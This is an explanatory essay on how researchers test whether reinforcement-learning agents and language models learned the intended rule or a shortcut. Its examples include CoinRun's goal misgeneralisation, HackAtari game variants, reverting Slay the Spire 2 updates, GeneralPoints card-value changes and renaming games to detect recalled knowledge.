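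Splitting training and test levels along a feature can expose a shortcut that testing on reachable states would miss. In *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), an agent must walk to the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour, so an agent on the shortest path can choose the right direction from the colour alone. A standard agent, which trained mostly on those paths, failed on a background colour it had never seen. An agent that began each episode by exploring before it started to learn succeeded, because it had met each colour in many parts of the grid, where the colour no longer predicted the right direction.

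A card game offers a cleaner feature to split on, because its cards have ranks. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to imitate a solver, a program that computes near-optimal play without explaining it. For each situation, the model writes several explanations of the solver's choice. The method keeps the explanations that make the model more likely to predict that choice, and trains the model on them together with the solver's strategy.

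One test uses a ten-rank version of Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game in which each player holds one card and shares another with the opponent. The model was trained only on 2s, 4s, 6s, 8s and 10s, then tested only on 3s, 5s, 7s, 9s and jacks. Apart from the jack, every new rank lies between two familiar ones. A player who had learned how card strength affects betting should have a good idea of what to do with a 5 after training on 4s and 6s.

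Yang and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the model's betting probabilities were from the solver's. The divergence is zero when the two match. For example, if the solver folds half the time and the model folds nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which of them is the reference.

| Training method | Divergence on unseen ranks |
|---|---|
| Shared starting point for the two methods that use reasoning | 2.462 |
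| Solver's actions only, no reasoning | 2.110 |
| Model's own best attempts at reasoning | 2.071 |
| LeAct | 0.716 |

LeAct's error was about a third of the other trained models' error, but still an order of magnitude above the 0.037 it reached when training covered the whole game. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method makes the failure on new ranks less catastrophic but does not achieve "clean transfer". That seems right. The explanations helped the model carry part of the strategy over to new cards, but much of what it had learned still depended on the ranks in its training hands. The test was also easier for a language model than for a network with no prior exposure to numbers, since ordinary text contains plenty of evidence that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

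They used a random split for a much larger game, Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion possible situations. On 20,000 situations held out at random, LeAct's divergence was 0.0019, against 0.0053 and 0.0145 for the other two trained models. Most situations in Flop Hold'em have a nearly obvious best action, which keeps the average divergence low for every model, so the difference between 0.0019 and 0.716 doesn't measure the effect of a feature split. A random split of the Leduc hands would be a fairer comparison.

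### The coin that never moved

CoinRun always places the coin at the right-hand end of the level, whatever the seed. An agent that has learned "reach the coin" therefore behaves identically to one that has learned "go right" on every level the standard generator can make. The deep network that solved 98% of unseen levels could have been following either rule.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the rules by moving the coin. The trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would have failed differently, by losing its abilities.

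The score on these altered levels also needs a baseline, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and when it missed one it kept going right. More training levels of the same kind couldn't have corrected this.

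A small number of different training levels could change what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it.

The level ends in a wall, so the agent might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "reach the coin" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, which rules out "go to the wall" as a description of its behaviour. But the critic, the network that rates states, gave its highest values to states next to the wall, so two networks in the same trained system had learned different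 substitutes for the coin.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when training can leave the wrong goal in place. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the true one. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a fraction α of the training levels do distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall is at most

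(1 − α)·0 + α·1 = α

Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it stops within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal. The result doesn't imply that it will, and the agents trained with 2% of coins moved show that a small α can be enough to avoid this in practice. In standard CoinRun, α is zero, so even perfect training could produce either rule.

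If 1% of the test levels distinguish the two rules, an agent with the wrong rule loses at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. A tester who suspects a particular shortcut should therefore report results on those levels separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest finding such levels during training by having an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An idealised form of this method provably prevents the agent from learning the wrong rule, while current versions make this less common but don't always prevent it.

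It is hard to guess which cue an agent has learned to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly followed the colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross, with a new maze in every episode, then had them choose between pairs of objects with other combinations of shape and colour. These agents usually followed shape instead, and their choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the favoured one in about 90% of held-out pairs. Because the cross had always been red during training, an agent looking for crosses and an agent looking for red things would have done equally well in any new maze with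 the same red cross.

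## Changing one feature of a familiar game

Brown and Young changed the shapes and colours of the objects to find out which cue their agents followed. The same method works on the rules of a game. A tester takes a game the agent already plays well, changes one thing about it, and runs the frozen agent on the resulting rule variant.

The tester first names the cue the agent may be relying on, then finds a way to change it without changing the rest of the game. Before running the agent, the tester writes down what each candidate rule would lead the agent to do in the changed game.

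In Pong, some agents turned out to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Suppose the opponent freezes after each return until the agent hits the ball back. An agent that follows the ball should do at least as well as before. An agent that follows the opponent will wait level with the spot where the opponent struck the ball, so it should reach nearly flat shots and miss most others. A third possibility is that the agent's network may break down whenever the picture differs from those it trained on.

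| Change to Pong | Agent follows the ball | Agent follows the opponent | Network fails on unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent invisible | keeps winning | loses | may lose |
| Opponent freezes after its return | keeps winning | loses most points | less likely to lose |
| Whole picture shifted slightly | keeps winning | keeps winning | may lose |

Shifting the picture is a control for the other two changes. It keeps the distances between objects the same, so an agent that follows either the ball or the opponent should play no worse.

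Every variant includes some unfamiliar input, because rules that agreed throughout training can differ only in states the agent hasn't met. A tester can at best keep the unfamiliar part small and run a control that is at least as unfamiliar.

### Why an easier variant is more telling

If the tester doubles the speed of the ball and the agent starts losing, its rule may work only at the old speed. But the paddle may also be too slow to reach the ball, whatever rule the agent uses. Blüml and colleagues made the games simpler instead, pointing out that most earlier robustness tests made tasks more complex and that people struggle with those versions too. An agent that has learned to cross a road when no car is coming should have no trouble once all the cars have stopped. If it fails, the failure can't be explained by a harder task.

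Testers need to check whether a variant is simpler. They can ask people who have practised the original game to play the variant, which shows how hard the change is for someone with the old game's habits. They can also train a new agent on the variant from scratch, which shows what score the same kind of agent can reach.

Removing a danger can also remove a source of points. In Donkey Kong, a player climbs to the top of a building while jumping over rolling barrels, and each jump earns points. Removing the barrels makes the game easier, but an agent that relied on the jumps for points now earns nothing until it reaches the top, so its score can drop to zero.

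### How HackAtari edits a game

HackAtari is a collection of altered Atari games. The games' source code is not openly available, so HackAtari's developers change each game's working memory while it runs. Delfosse and colleagues describe the technique in the first HackAtari paper, from 2024. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Writing 0 into all the colour cells turns every car black. Writing the same number into all the movement cells makes the cars travel in line, and other edits stop them.

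An edit can fail without warning. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. A tester who changed only cell 50 might wrongly conclude that the agent is robust to changes in the paddle's position.

To freeze the opponent, a program compares the ball's current and previous positions at each step. If the ball is heading towards the agent, the program puts the opponent's paddle back where it was when it last touched the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent plays normally again. Other variants, such as a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man, need an edit only at the start of an episode.

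The 2024 paper includes a small test with both kinds of control. The agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained on 10 million frames of each game. The human scores are averages over at least three people, who practised on the original game.

| Variant | Agent: original game | Agent: variant | New agent trained on variant | People: original game | People: variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
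| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
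| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The agents did worse in every variant, while people improved in all but Boxing, where losing an arm makes the game harder rather than simpler. In Pong, the most convincing case, the original agent went from winning by 16 points to losing by nearly 13 against the freezing opponent. A new agent trained against that opponent won by 18, so the variant is winnable. The original agent still did better than random play, which scored −20.1. This is consistent with the agent still reaching the flat shots.

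The human scores for Pong are weaker evidence than they seem that the variant isn't harder. People lost the original game by almost 14 points, and the largest possible loss is 21, so their scores could not fall much further. They also ended up level with the agent on the variant, so the two differ only in how much their scores changed. The new agent's score is better evidence that the variant isn't harder.

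The zeros in Donkey Kong and Kangaroo are ambiguous. They confirm that the original agents hadn't learned to reach the goal. But agents trained on the variants didn't learn to either, which suggests that PPO agents rarely reached the goal by chance during training, whatever cues the original agents relied on.

Making the cars black in Freeway changes only their colour, so it shouldn't make the game easier, yet people's scores rose by nearly eight points. Practice could explain the rise, and so could chance, since there were so few players. Either could also have inflated the human gains in other games.

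### The larger study

Blüml and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale in 2025, with people playing 15 of the games. The paper says in one passage that 160 participants completed the study and in another that 134 did, but the analysis uses 128. The results therefore leave out either a fifth of those who finished or only six people. If a fifth are missing, it would matter whether they were the weak players. The text also counts 30 variants, while the main chart and a table of results have 32, drawn from 17 games, though the two extra variants make little difference to the overall pattern.

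The agents included IMPALA, which trains a network on many copies of a game at once, and several that receive information about objects. IMPALA's score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Scores fell least for decision trees that work from objects. Blüml and colleagues conclude that trained agents consistently rely on shortcuts. As examples, their project page describes agents that fail to cross a road when no traffic is moving and agents that fail to catch the ball in Pong when the opponent is easier to beat.

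In Freeway, two layouts of stopped cars gave opposite results, so it is too broad to conclude that agents can't cross a road with stopped cars. The result depends on where the cars stop, and a tester who wants to know whether an agent relies on moving traffic would have to try several layouts.

Ms. Pac-Man shows why the human scores are necessary. In the small 2024 test, people scored higher in the new maze, though their scores varied enormously. In the larger study, both people and agents scored lower. The new maze may be harder for anyone whose habits come from the old one, so a lower score is weak evidence of a shortcut. Pong remains a problem in the larger study because people again scored close to the minimum.

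### Unfamiliar input or a wrong rule

A sceptic could accept all these scores but still argue that the agents hadn't learned the wrong rules. A network with a good rule might play badly because it can't recognise what is on the altered screen, much as a chess player might blunder with pieces in an unfamiliar design.

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and then moved the picture within its empty border, without cutting anything off or changing the game. An agent working from pixels lost 88% of its performance. In Pong it went from winning by 17 points to losing by 19. No rule about balls and paddles could account for this drop, because the distances between objects had not changed.

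*Physical Atari* (2026) describes agents that play through a robot, the Robotroller. After learning six games for six hours on one robot, the agents did worse in all six on a second, slightly different robot. Even a tiny mismatch in timing can badly damage play in Pong, although the game is the same.

Blüml and colleagues' results with object-based agents partly answer the sceptic. One method of building them, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), blanks out every pixel outside the objects before the picture reaches the network. The object-based agents coped with changes of colour, but many changes to gameplay still lowered their scores, so new colours can't be the reason for those failures.

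New positions could be, though. Derstroff and colleagues compared agents that differ only in how they receive positions. One kind gets the coordinates of each object on the screen. The other gets each object's distance from an anchor, usually the player's own character, so that "five pixels to my right" is the same input everywhere. They tested both on one HackAtari variant from each of ten games and measured how much of its performance each agent retained:

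retained performance = (score in variant − lowest possible score) / (score in original − lowest possible score)

By this measure, the 2024 Pong agent retained (−12.6 + 21) / (16.0 + 21), or 23%, of its performance. The agents given screen coordinates lost 30% or 62%, depending on the type of network, while the same two networks lost only 4% and 7% when given relative positions. Much of the apparent failure to cope with new gameplay therefore came from the format of the input.

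The agents with screen coordinates may have lacked general rules, rather than having good rules and misreading the screen. An agent that has to learn separately what to do at each place on the screen has a collection of narrow rules, each of which applies only where it was trained. For someone who only wants to know whether the agent will cope with a variant, "it has a narrow rule" and "it can't handle unfamiliar input" may describe the same defect. The distinction matters to someone who wants to fix the agent, because a change of coordinates can repair a policy that fails in new positions but won't necessarily repair one that chases the wrong object.

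Networks that used relative positions also did poorly in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The two networks' scores fell from 2,449 to 214 and from 3,643 to 241, while the pixel agent's score fell from 3,907 to 466.

The pixel agent lost only 7% overall on these ten variants, which seems inconsistent with IMPALA's large losses. The difference is partly because Derstroff and colleagues used an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. The pixel agent kept at least 84% of its score in eight games but lost more than 80% in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and the mean largely excludes those two losses. Derstroff and colleagues also chose their own variants and trained their own agents, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

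Derstroff and colleagues' results for Pong are harder to reconcile with earlier work. The original finding was that hiding the opponent reduced conventional networks to about the level of random play. Their pixel agent won by 17 points whether the opponent was visible or hidden. One of their object-based networks scored 18 in the original game. With the opponent hidden, it fell to −19 when given screen coordinates but stayed at 18 when given relative ones.

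So particular trained networks learn to follow the opponent, but Pong doesn't require every agent to do so. The new pixel agent can evidently play without the opponent's position. It may still use that position when the opponent is visible, since a network could follow the opponent's paddle when it can and rely on the ball otherwise. The freezing opponent would test this, because it leaves the misleading cue on the screen.

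### Undoing an official update one change at a time

HackAtari's developers had to guess which changes would be revealing. The makers of a commercial game change its rules for their own reasons, often dozens at a time, and a researcher with the game's code can undo each one. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through three acts. Their agent, SpireZero, learned only from its own play, with a separate copy for each playable character. The copies for the five original characters eventually won 73% of games at the highest difficulty.

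The first update arrived when the agents were winning roughly 40% to 60% of their games. It changed 57 cards, 69 relics (items that the player collects) and 35 monsters. Wang and colleagues ran the agents on the new version without further training, and win rates fell by up to 10 percentage points. They fell most for the agents that had relied most on cards the update weakened.

They then built 78 switches, each of which restored one card, relic, potion or rule to its earlier behaviour. They measured the effect of each change as the win rate with only that change undone minus the win rate with the full update. For a character called the Ironclad, undoing the change to one card, *Forgotten Ritual*, brought back all 10 points. The other 77 changes together mattered little. Before the update, the card gave the player energy, which is used to play other cards, every time they played it. After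 the update, it did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn.

Measuring such effects is easier when both versions use the same random seeds, because the comparison then depends only on games whose result changed. If b is the number of games won only with the change undone, and c the number won only with it in place, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

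and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. Take an invented case with 2,000 games, the usual number in the study, of which 500 change their result. A 10-point effect means a difference of 200 games, for example 350 against 150, which gives z = 8.9. A one-point effect means 260 against 240, and z is only 0.9.

That limit mattered for the second update, in which nearly all the changes concerned a newer character, the Fool. Before running any games, Wang and colleagues recorded a forecast that the Fool's win rate would drop and the other five characters' would not change. The Fool's win rate fell from 55% to 21%, and the others moved by less than a percentage point on average. The list of changes made this fairly easy to predict, but recording the forecast first prevented the researchers from choosing an explanation to fit the results.

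This time the loss was spread over 40 cards, none of which accounted for more than a few points. Split evenly, the 34-point loss would be less than one point per card, a difference that would often be indistinguishable from chance over 2,000 games. The switches can show that the Fool's policy depended on many cards, but they can't reliably rank the minor ones.

### When single effects add up

Undoing changes one at a time can be misleading if the changes interact. For example, two cards might do the same job, so that the agent needs only one. If an update that weakens both lowers the agent's score by 10 points, restoring either card recovers all 10. The separate effects then add up to 20, twice the real loss. If the agent instead needs both cards, restoring only one recovers nothing, and the separate effects add up to zero.

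Wang and colleagues checked for this by assembling 12 artificial updates from random halves of the first real one. The sum of the single effects predicted the loss from each artificial update with a correlation of 0.98. But one card, *Forgotten Ritual*, accounted for almost the whole loss from the real update, so artificial updates that included it should produce a loss of about 10 points and the others almost none. That alone would produce a high correlation, however the other 77 changes interacted.

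The second update was a better check because no single card dominated it. Wang and colleagues split it into random halves six times, and the effects of the two halves added up to nearly the whole loss. Strong interactions between the halves would have made the sum clearly smaller or larger than the loss.

The agent's style of play may be part of the reason. Compared with strong human players, SpireZero almost never takes cards that are useful only in combination with others. Undoing one change at a time should work best on a policy that values each card separately, and could work much worse on a player who builds a deck around five cards that depend on one another.

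### What a restored score leaves open

Reverting a change identifies a feature of the game that the frozen policy's success depends on, but it doesn't show that the dependence was a mistake. The Pong agent and the agent that took *Forgotten Ritual* both lost points when their games changed, but only the Pong agent had been using a shortcut. The opponent's paddle never made a shot good, whereas *Forgotten Ritual* did grant energy in the old version, so taking it was sound play.

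The agent's dependence on *Forgotten Ritual* may not have been necessary, either. The original policy lost 10 points without the card, but with further training the Ironclad agent regained its old level by giving the card up. This took three to five hours and about 3% of the experience that learning from scratch had required. When Wang and colleagues returned the retrained agent to the old version of the game, it ignored the card and won as often as an agent that had never left that version.

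The agent playing the Fool recovered far more slowly. After 300 million further decisions it had regained only 10 of the 34 lost points, no faster than it had first learned the character. Its knowledge may have been largely specific to individual cards, with no broader rule for judging a changed card, so it had to learn each of the 40 changes separately. But the update may also have made the Fool weaker, in which case 55% might no longer be achievable. Training an agent from scratch on the new version would help separate these explanations, as retraining did for the freezing opponent in Pong.

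A win rate also can't show which part of a changed rule the agent fails to handle. To find out, Wang and colleagues set up positions in which the Ironclad agent held *Forgotten Ritual* and a card that could satisfy its new condition. The agent rarely wasted the ritual by playing it too soon. It often played the ritual after the researchers played the other card for it, but it seldom played the other card first on its own. AlphaDefect, which another team built with a different network and inputs, behaved the same way. Both agents could recognise that the condition was met and act on it, but had not learned to meet it themselves.

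These tests need the policy from before the update. After the Ironclad agent had adapted, Wang and colleagues restored *Forgotten Ritual*'s original rule and offered the card 156 times, but the agent never took it. In further training, the agent continued to avoid the card for roughly 200 million decisions. It needed 400 to 500 million decisions to regain half its former preference for the card, although it had lost half within about 35 million. A tester who had only the adapted agent would find that restoring the original rule made no difference, and could wrongly conclude that the card had never mattered.

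An effect of zero is ambiguous even with the right policy. The agent may have a rule broad enough to cover both versions of a card, or it may never use the card. The second update strengthened 12 of the Fool's cards, and the agent had almost never taken eight of them. Changes to those eight could not have moved its win rate much, so a steady score there is no evidence of a general rule. The tester has to check how often the agent uses the changed feature before counting a steady score in the agent's favour.

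## Changing rules and names to test language models

SpireZero learned *Slay the Spire 2* only by playing it, so any outdated habit it showed after an update must have come from its own games. A language model may already have been trained on a game's rules, strategy guides and forum posts, so a good score may come from recalled advice. A bad score after a rule change is also ambiguous, because the model may have overlooked or misread the sentence announcing the change, even though it could have played well under the new rule.

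Testers use two kinds of edit to separate these possibilities. Changing a rule but keeping the names may make the advice a model recalls wrong. If testers change only the names, the advice stays correct, but the model has more trouble connecting it with the game it is playing.

### A king worth ten or thirteen

A rule change in a card game is central to a dispute about how to train language models. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning a model, which means training it further after it has learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, while in reinforcement learning it writes its own and receives a reward when they are correct.

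In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's value exactly once to make 24. The prompt gives the values of the jack, queen and king, which were all 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

Take a king, a 7, a 5 and a 2. Under the training rule, the values simply add up:

10 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 24

With the king worth 13, the same sum comes to 27, and a correct answer is

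7 × 5 − 13 + 2 = 24

A model that has learned to search for combinations should be able to solve both versions, but one that has memorised which equation goes with which cards will repeat its first equation on the second.

Chu and colleagues also used V-IRL, a task in which the model follows written directions through the streets of real cities. They trained the model with compass directions such as "northwest" and tested it with relative ones such as "slightly left". This changes more than the vocabulary, because "left" means west to someone facing north but north to someone facing east.

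The table shows results under the unseen rules, as percentages of hands solved in GeneralPoints and of correct individual steps in navigation.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

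Chu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning teaches models rules that carry over to new variants, while supervised fine-tuning tends to make them memorise the training data. They found the same contrast when they trained models on cards with black suits and tested them on cards with red suits.

The harm from supervised fine-tuning is clear in all four rows. The card game offers much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught a general rule, because the model still failed on 85% of hands with the new values. The comparison also separates the two methods less fully than the paper's title suggests, because the reinforcement-learning models had first gone through some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of their answers. Models could also revise their answers after feedback from a checking program, and allowing more attempts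 improved generalisation. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting mistakes rather than applying the new rule correctly the first time.

The 1.3% in the third row is suspiciously low, because a model guessing at random among a few permitted actions would get far more steps right. The fine-tuned model probably kept giving compass directions, which the new version doesn't accept.

### Old card values or bad arithmetic

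With the king worth 13, the answers "10 + 7 + 5 + 2" and "13 + 7 + 5 + 2" both score zero. The first would be correct under the old rule. The second uses the new value but doesn't reach 24. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, separated the two mistakes by checking whether each answer was valid. A valid answer uses the card values stated in the prompt and forms a legal equation, whatever the total. The success rate is then a product:

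success rate = share of answers that are valid × share of valid answers that equal 24

A success rate of 3.4% could come from trouble with the instruction to use the new values or from trouble with the arithmetic. The model might have used the new values in only 5% of its answers and got 68% of those right, or used them in 68% of its answers and got only 5% of those right.

Lin and colleagues ran new experiments with GeneralPoints, a card game, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts gave them other labels, such as 1 for up, without changing the puzzle or its solution. During supervised fine-tuning, success with the new instructions typically rose for a while, then fell to near zero. The share of valid answers started high and then dropped rapidly. So the models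 could follow changed instructions at first but lost that ability during training. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception, keeping some of its success in GeneralPoints.

Lin and colleagues built "fake environments" to test whether the skill itself had survived. In these, the prompt gives the new instruction, but the scoring program still applies the old rule. If the prompt makes the king worth 5, for example, the program marks 7 × 2 + 5 + 5 = 24 wrong, even though it follows the prompt, and gives full marks to 10 + 7 + 5 + 2, which uses the king's old value of 10. In Sokoban, and for one of the two models in GeneralPoints, success in the fake environment closely matched success under the training rule. The models could still solve the problems, but they were following the old instructions.

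Lin and colleagues blame the fixed wording of the training prompts. The sentence about card values never varied, so the model could ignore it without losing accuracy in training. The rules "a king is worth 10" and "a king is worth whatever the prompt says" gave the same answer in every training example, much as a Pong agent could rely on either the ball or the opponent's paddle in ordinary play.

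Varying the sentence largely fixed the problem, as it should if this explanation is right. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues replaced the four move names with random words in every training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. For GeneralPoints, they trained with several sets of card values, such as one where all face cards were worth 8 and another where jack, queen and king were worth 7, 8 and 9. Success on unseen instructions rose markedly, success in the fake environments collapsed, and performance under the original rule stayed high.

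The varied training also changes what a good test result means. A model trained with face cards worth 8 and 9 has practised looking up their value in the prompt, so a test with face cards worth 5 requires it to use a new value but not to make a new kind of adjustment. Success on that test would be enough to claim that the model can use any card values a prompt might state. It wouldn't show that the model could cope if the prompt changed the target from 24 to 30, or allowed it to leave out one card.

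The original test also combined an unfamiliar instruction with unfamiliar numbers, because it used card values of 11, 12 and 13, while no card was worth more than 10 under the training rule. Lin and colleagues therefore included tests with face cards worth 5 or 7, which the models already knew from the number cards. Such tests should also use only hands that contain a face card, because the rule change doesn't affect other hands. About a third of hands dealt from an ordinary shuffled pack would contain no face card.

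### What the fine-tuning examples cover

Varied prompts alone weren't enough when Lin and colleagues made the tasks harder, with larger Sokoban grids, a second box, five cards instead of four, and numbers from 14 to 19. Models trained only on final answers did much worse on these tasks. Models trained on worked reasoning did markedly better, and with varied prompts as well they matched or beat reinforcement learning. But the worked reasoning came from another language model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. The results therefore show that supervised fine-tuning could pass on what reinforcement learning had found, but not that it could find the same thing without reinforcement learning.

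Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at how much the training examples cover. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve other tasks, including science questions and planning. These tests measure transfer between subjects rather than adaptation to a changed rule, but they are relevant to the claim that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised fine-tuning memorizes.

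Hou and colleagues' first comparison resembled earlier ones. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on the same problems did worse. But reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while the supervised model saw one correct solution. Hou and colleagues then enlarged the supervised training set in stages. With about 39,000 solutions, the number of correct attempts in reinforcement learning, the supervised model scored nearly as well as the reinforcement-learning model. With about 138,000, including attempts with wrong final answers, it scored equally well. Training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from a larger model raised its score slightly more.

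Hou and colleagues suggest that larger training sets help because they contain rarer methods. They used a language model to label the methods in the solutions, then merged the labels into 138 methods, a few common and most rare. Larger sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them. This fits the card game, where training on one set of card values covered only one way of reading the prompt.

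Formatting errors may also have lowered some scores outside the card game. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly have ten options, one supervised model scored 1.1%, compared with 9.2% before fine-tuning and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the supervised model probably often failed to give its answer in a form the grader accepted. An average over twelve tasks can therefore mix lost ability with formatting errors, as the success rate did in GeneralPoints.

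Two teams have found that supervised fine-tuning on bare answers under a single fixed instruction makes models ignore changes to that instruction. The same fixed instruction did much less harm in reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning kept an advantage when the training data were equally narrow. One proposed reason is that reinforcement learning moves a model less far from its starting point. Lin and colleagues tried keeping supervised models close to their starting points, which helped, but less than varying the prompts did. The results do not support a general law that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Judging such a claim requires knowing which instructions varied in training, how many solutions each model saw, and who or what wrote those solutions.

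### Keeping the rules and changing the words

GeneralPoints tests habits acquired in fine-tuning. With a famous game, a tester also has to account for what the model read before fine-tuning. In *Cards Against Contamination*, AlRashed, Wang and Orabona point out that most language-model benchmarks based on two-player games use popular ones such as chess, whose best strategies are widely available online. They use a newly invented card game instead. Another option is renaming, which keeps the original game, its difficulty and its human records.

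The method replaces each term of the game with a new one and uses the same replacement everywhere. If "block" becomes "tarn", a card that gave 5 block now gives 5 tarn. The number of cards, their costs and their effects stay the same. A player who reasons from the rules can still work out the best move, but a model can no longer find advice about the game by matching its vocabulary.

The replacements have to be one-to-one, because if two cards received the same new name, the player would lose information that the original game gave. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) tested a larger loss of information on a *Slay the Spire 2* agent trained from scratch. Partway through training, they removed the identities of all cards, relics and enemies from its inputs, then continued training. The agent won none of 1,000 test games, compared with 57.3% for a copy that kept the identities. A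 renaming that isn't one-to-one could likewise cause a large drop in performance that has nothing to do with recall.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the idea to computer code. Its benchmark, SPARC, gives a model the program for a strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The model has to predict whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Many such strategies have well-known names. Tit-for-Tat, for instance, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so the correct prediction is yes. A model could get this right from the name alone, so SPARC removes the comments and disguises the names to make the model rely on the code.

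The largest renaming test of this kind uses the original *Slay the Spire*, the predecessor of the game that SpireZero plays. SpireBench, by Lowe and Keemink (2026), tests 20 language models on the complete game at its highest difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that the best models match the average human player but remain far behind experts. Lowe and Keemink also ran a version with every game term renamed consistently. According to Luo and colleagues, the comparison shows that the models' performance depends partly on prior knowledge of the game. They don't give the size of the effect, so recall could be a minor help or account for most of the score.

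We can't get that number from ordinary win rates. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models which could barely beat the game a few months earlier now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. In the sequel, which came out in March 2026, the best result at the highest difficulty is 35%. Models have had less chance to read about the sequel, but their better result there doesn't show that prior reading is useless, because the two games have different difficulty settings and the 20% also required beating an extra final boss. Renaming avoids this problem because it compares results on the same game with and without the original names.

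Even so, a drop after renaming can have causes other than recall. "Poison" suggests damage that continues over time, even to someone who has never played the game, and a nonsense word suggests nothing. Invented words may also make long instructions harder to follow. A tester could estimate this cost by renaming a newly invented game in the same way:

loss due to recall ≈ drop in the famous game − drop in the new game

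If renaming lowers the score by 15 points in the famous game and 5 in the new one, about 10 points are due to recall. This estimate assumes that unfamiliar words cause the same difficulty in both games, so the games should have instructions of similar length and vocabulary.

A score that stays steady when names change does not rule out recall either. A short program that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move is recognisable as Tit-for-Tat whatever its variables are called. A card game with the same numbers, costs and starting deck as *Slay the Spire* may also be recognisable under new names.

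### Signs that a model has seen the test before

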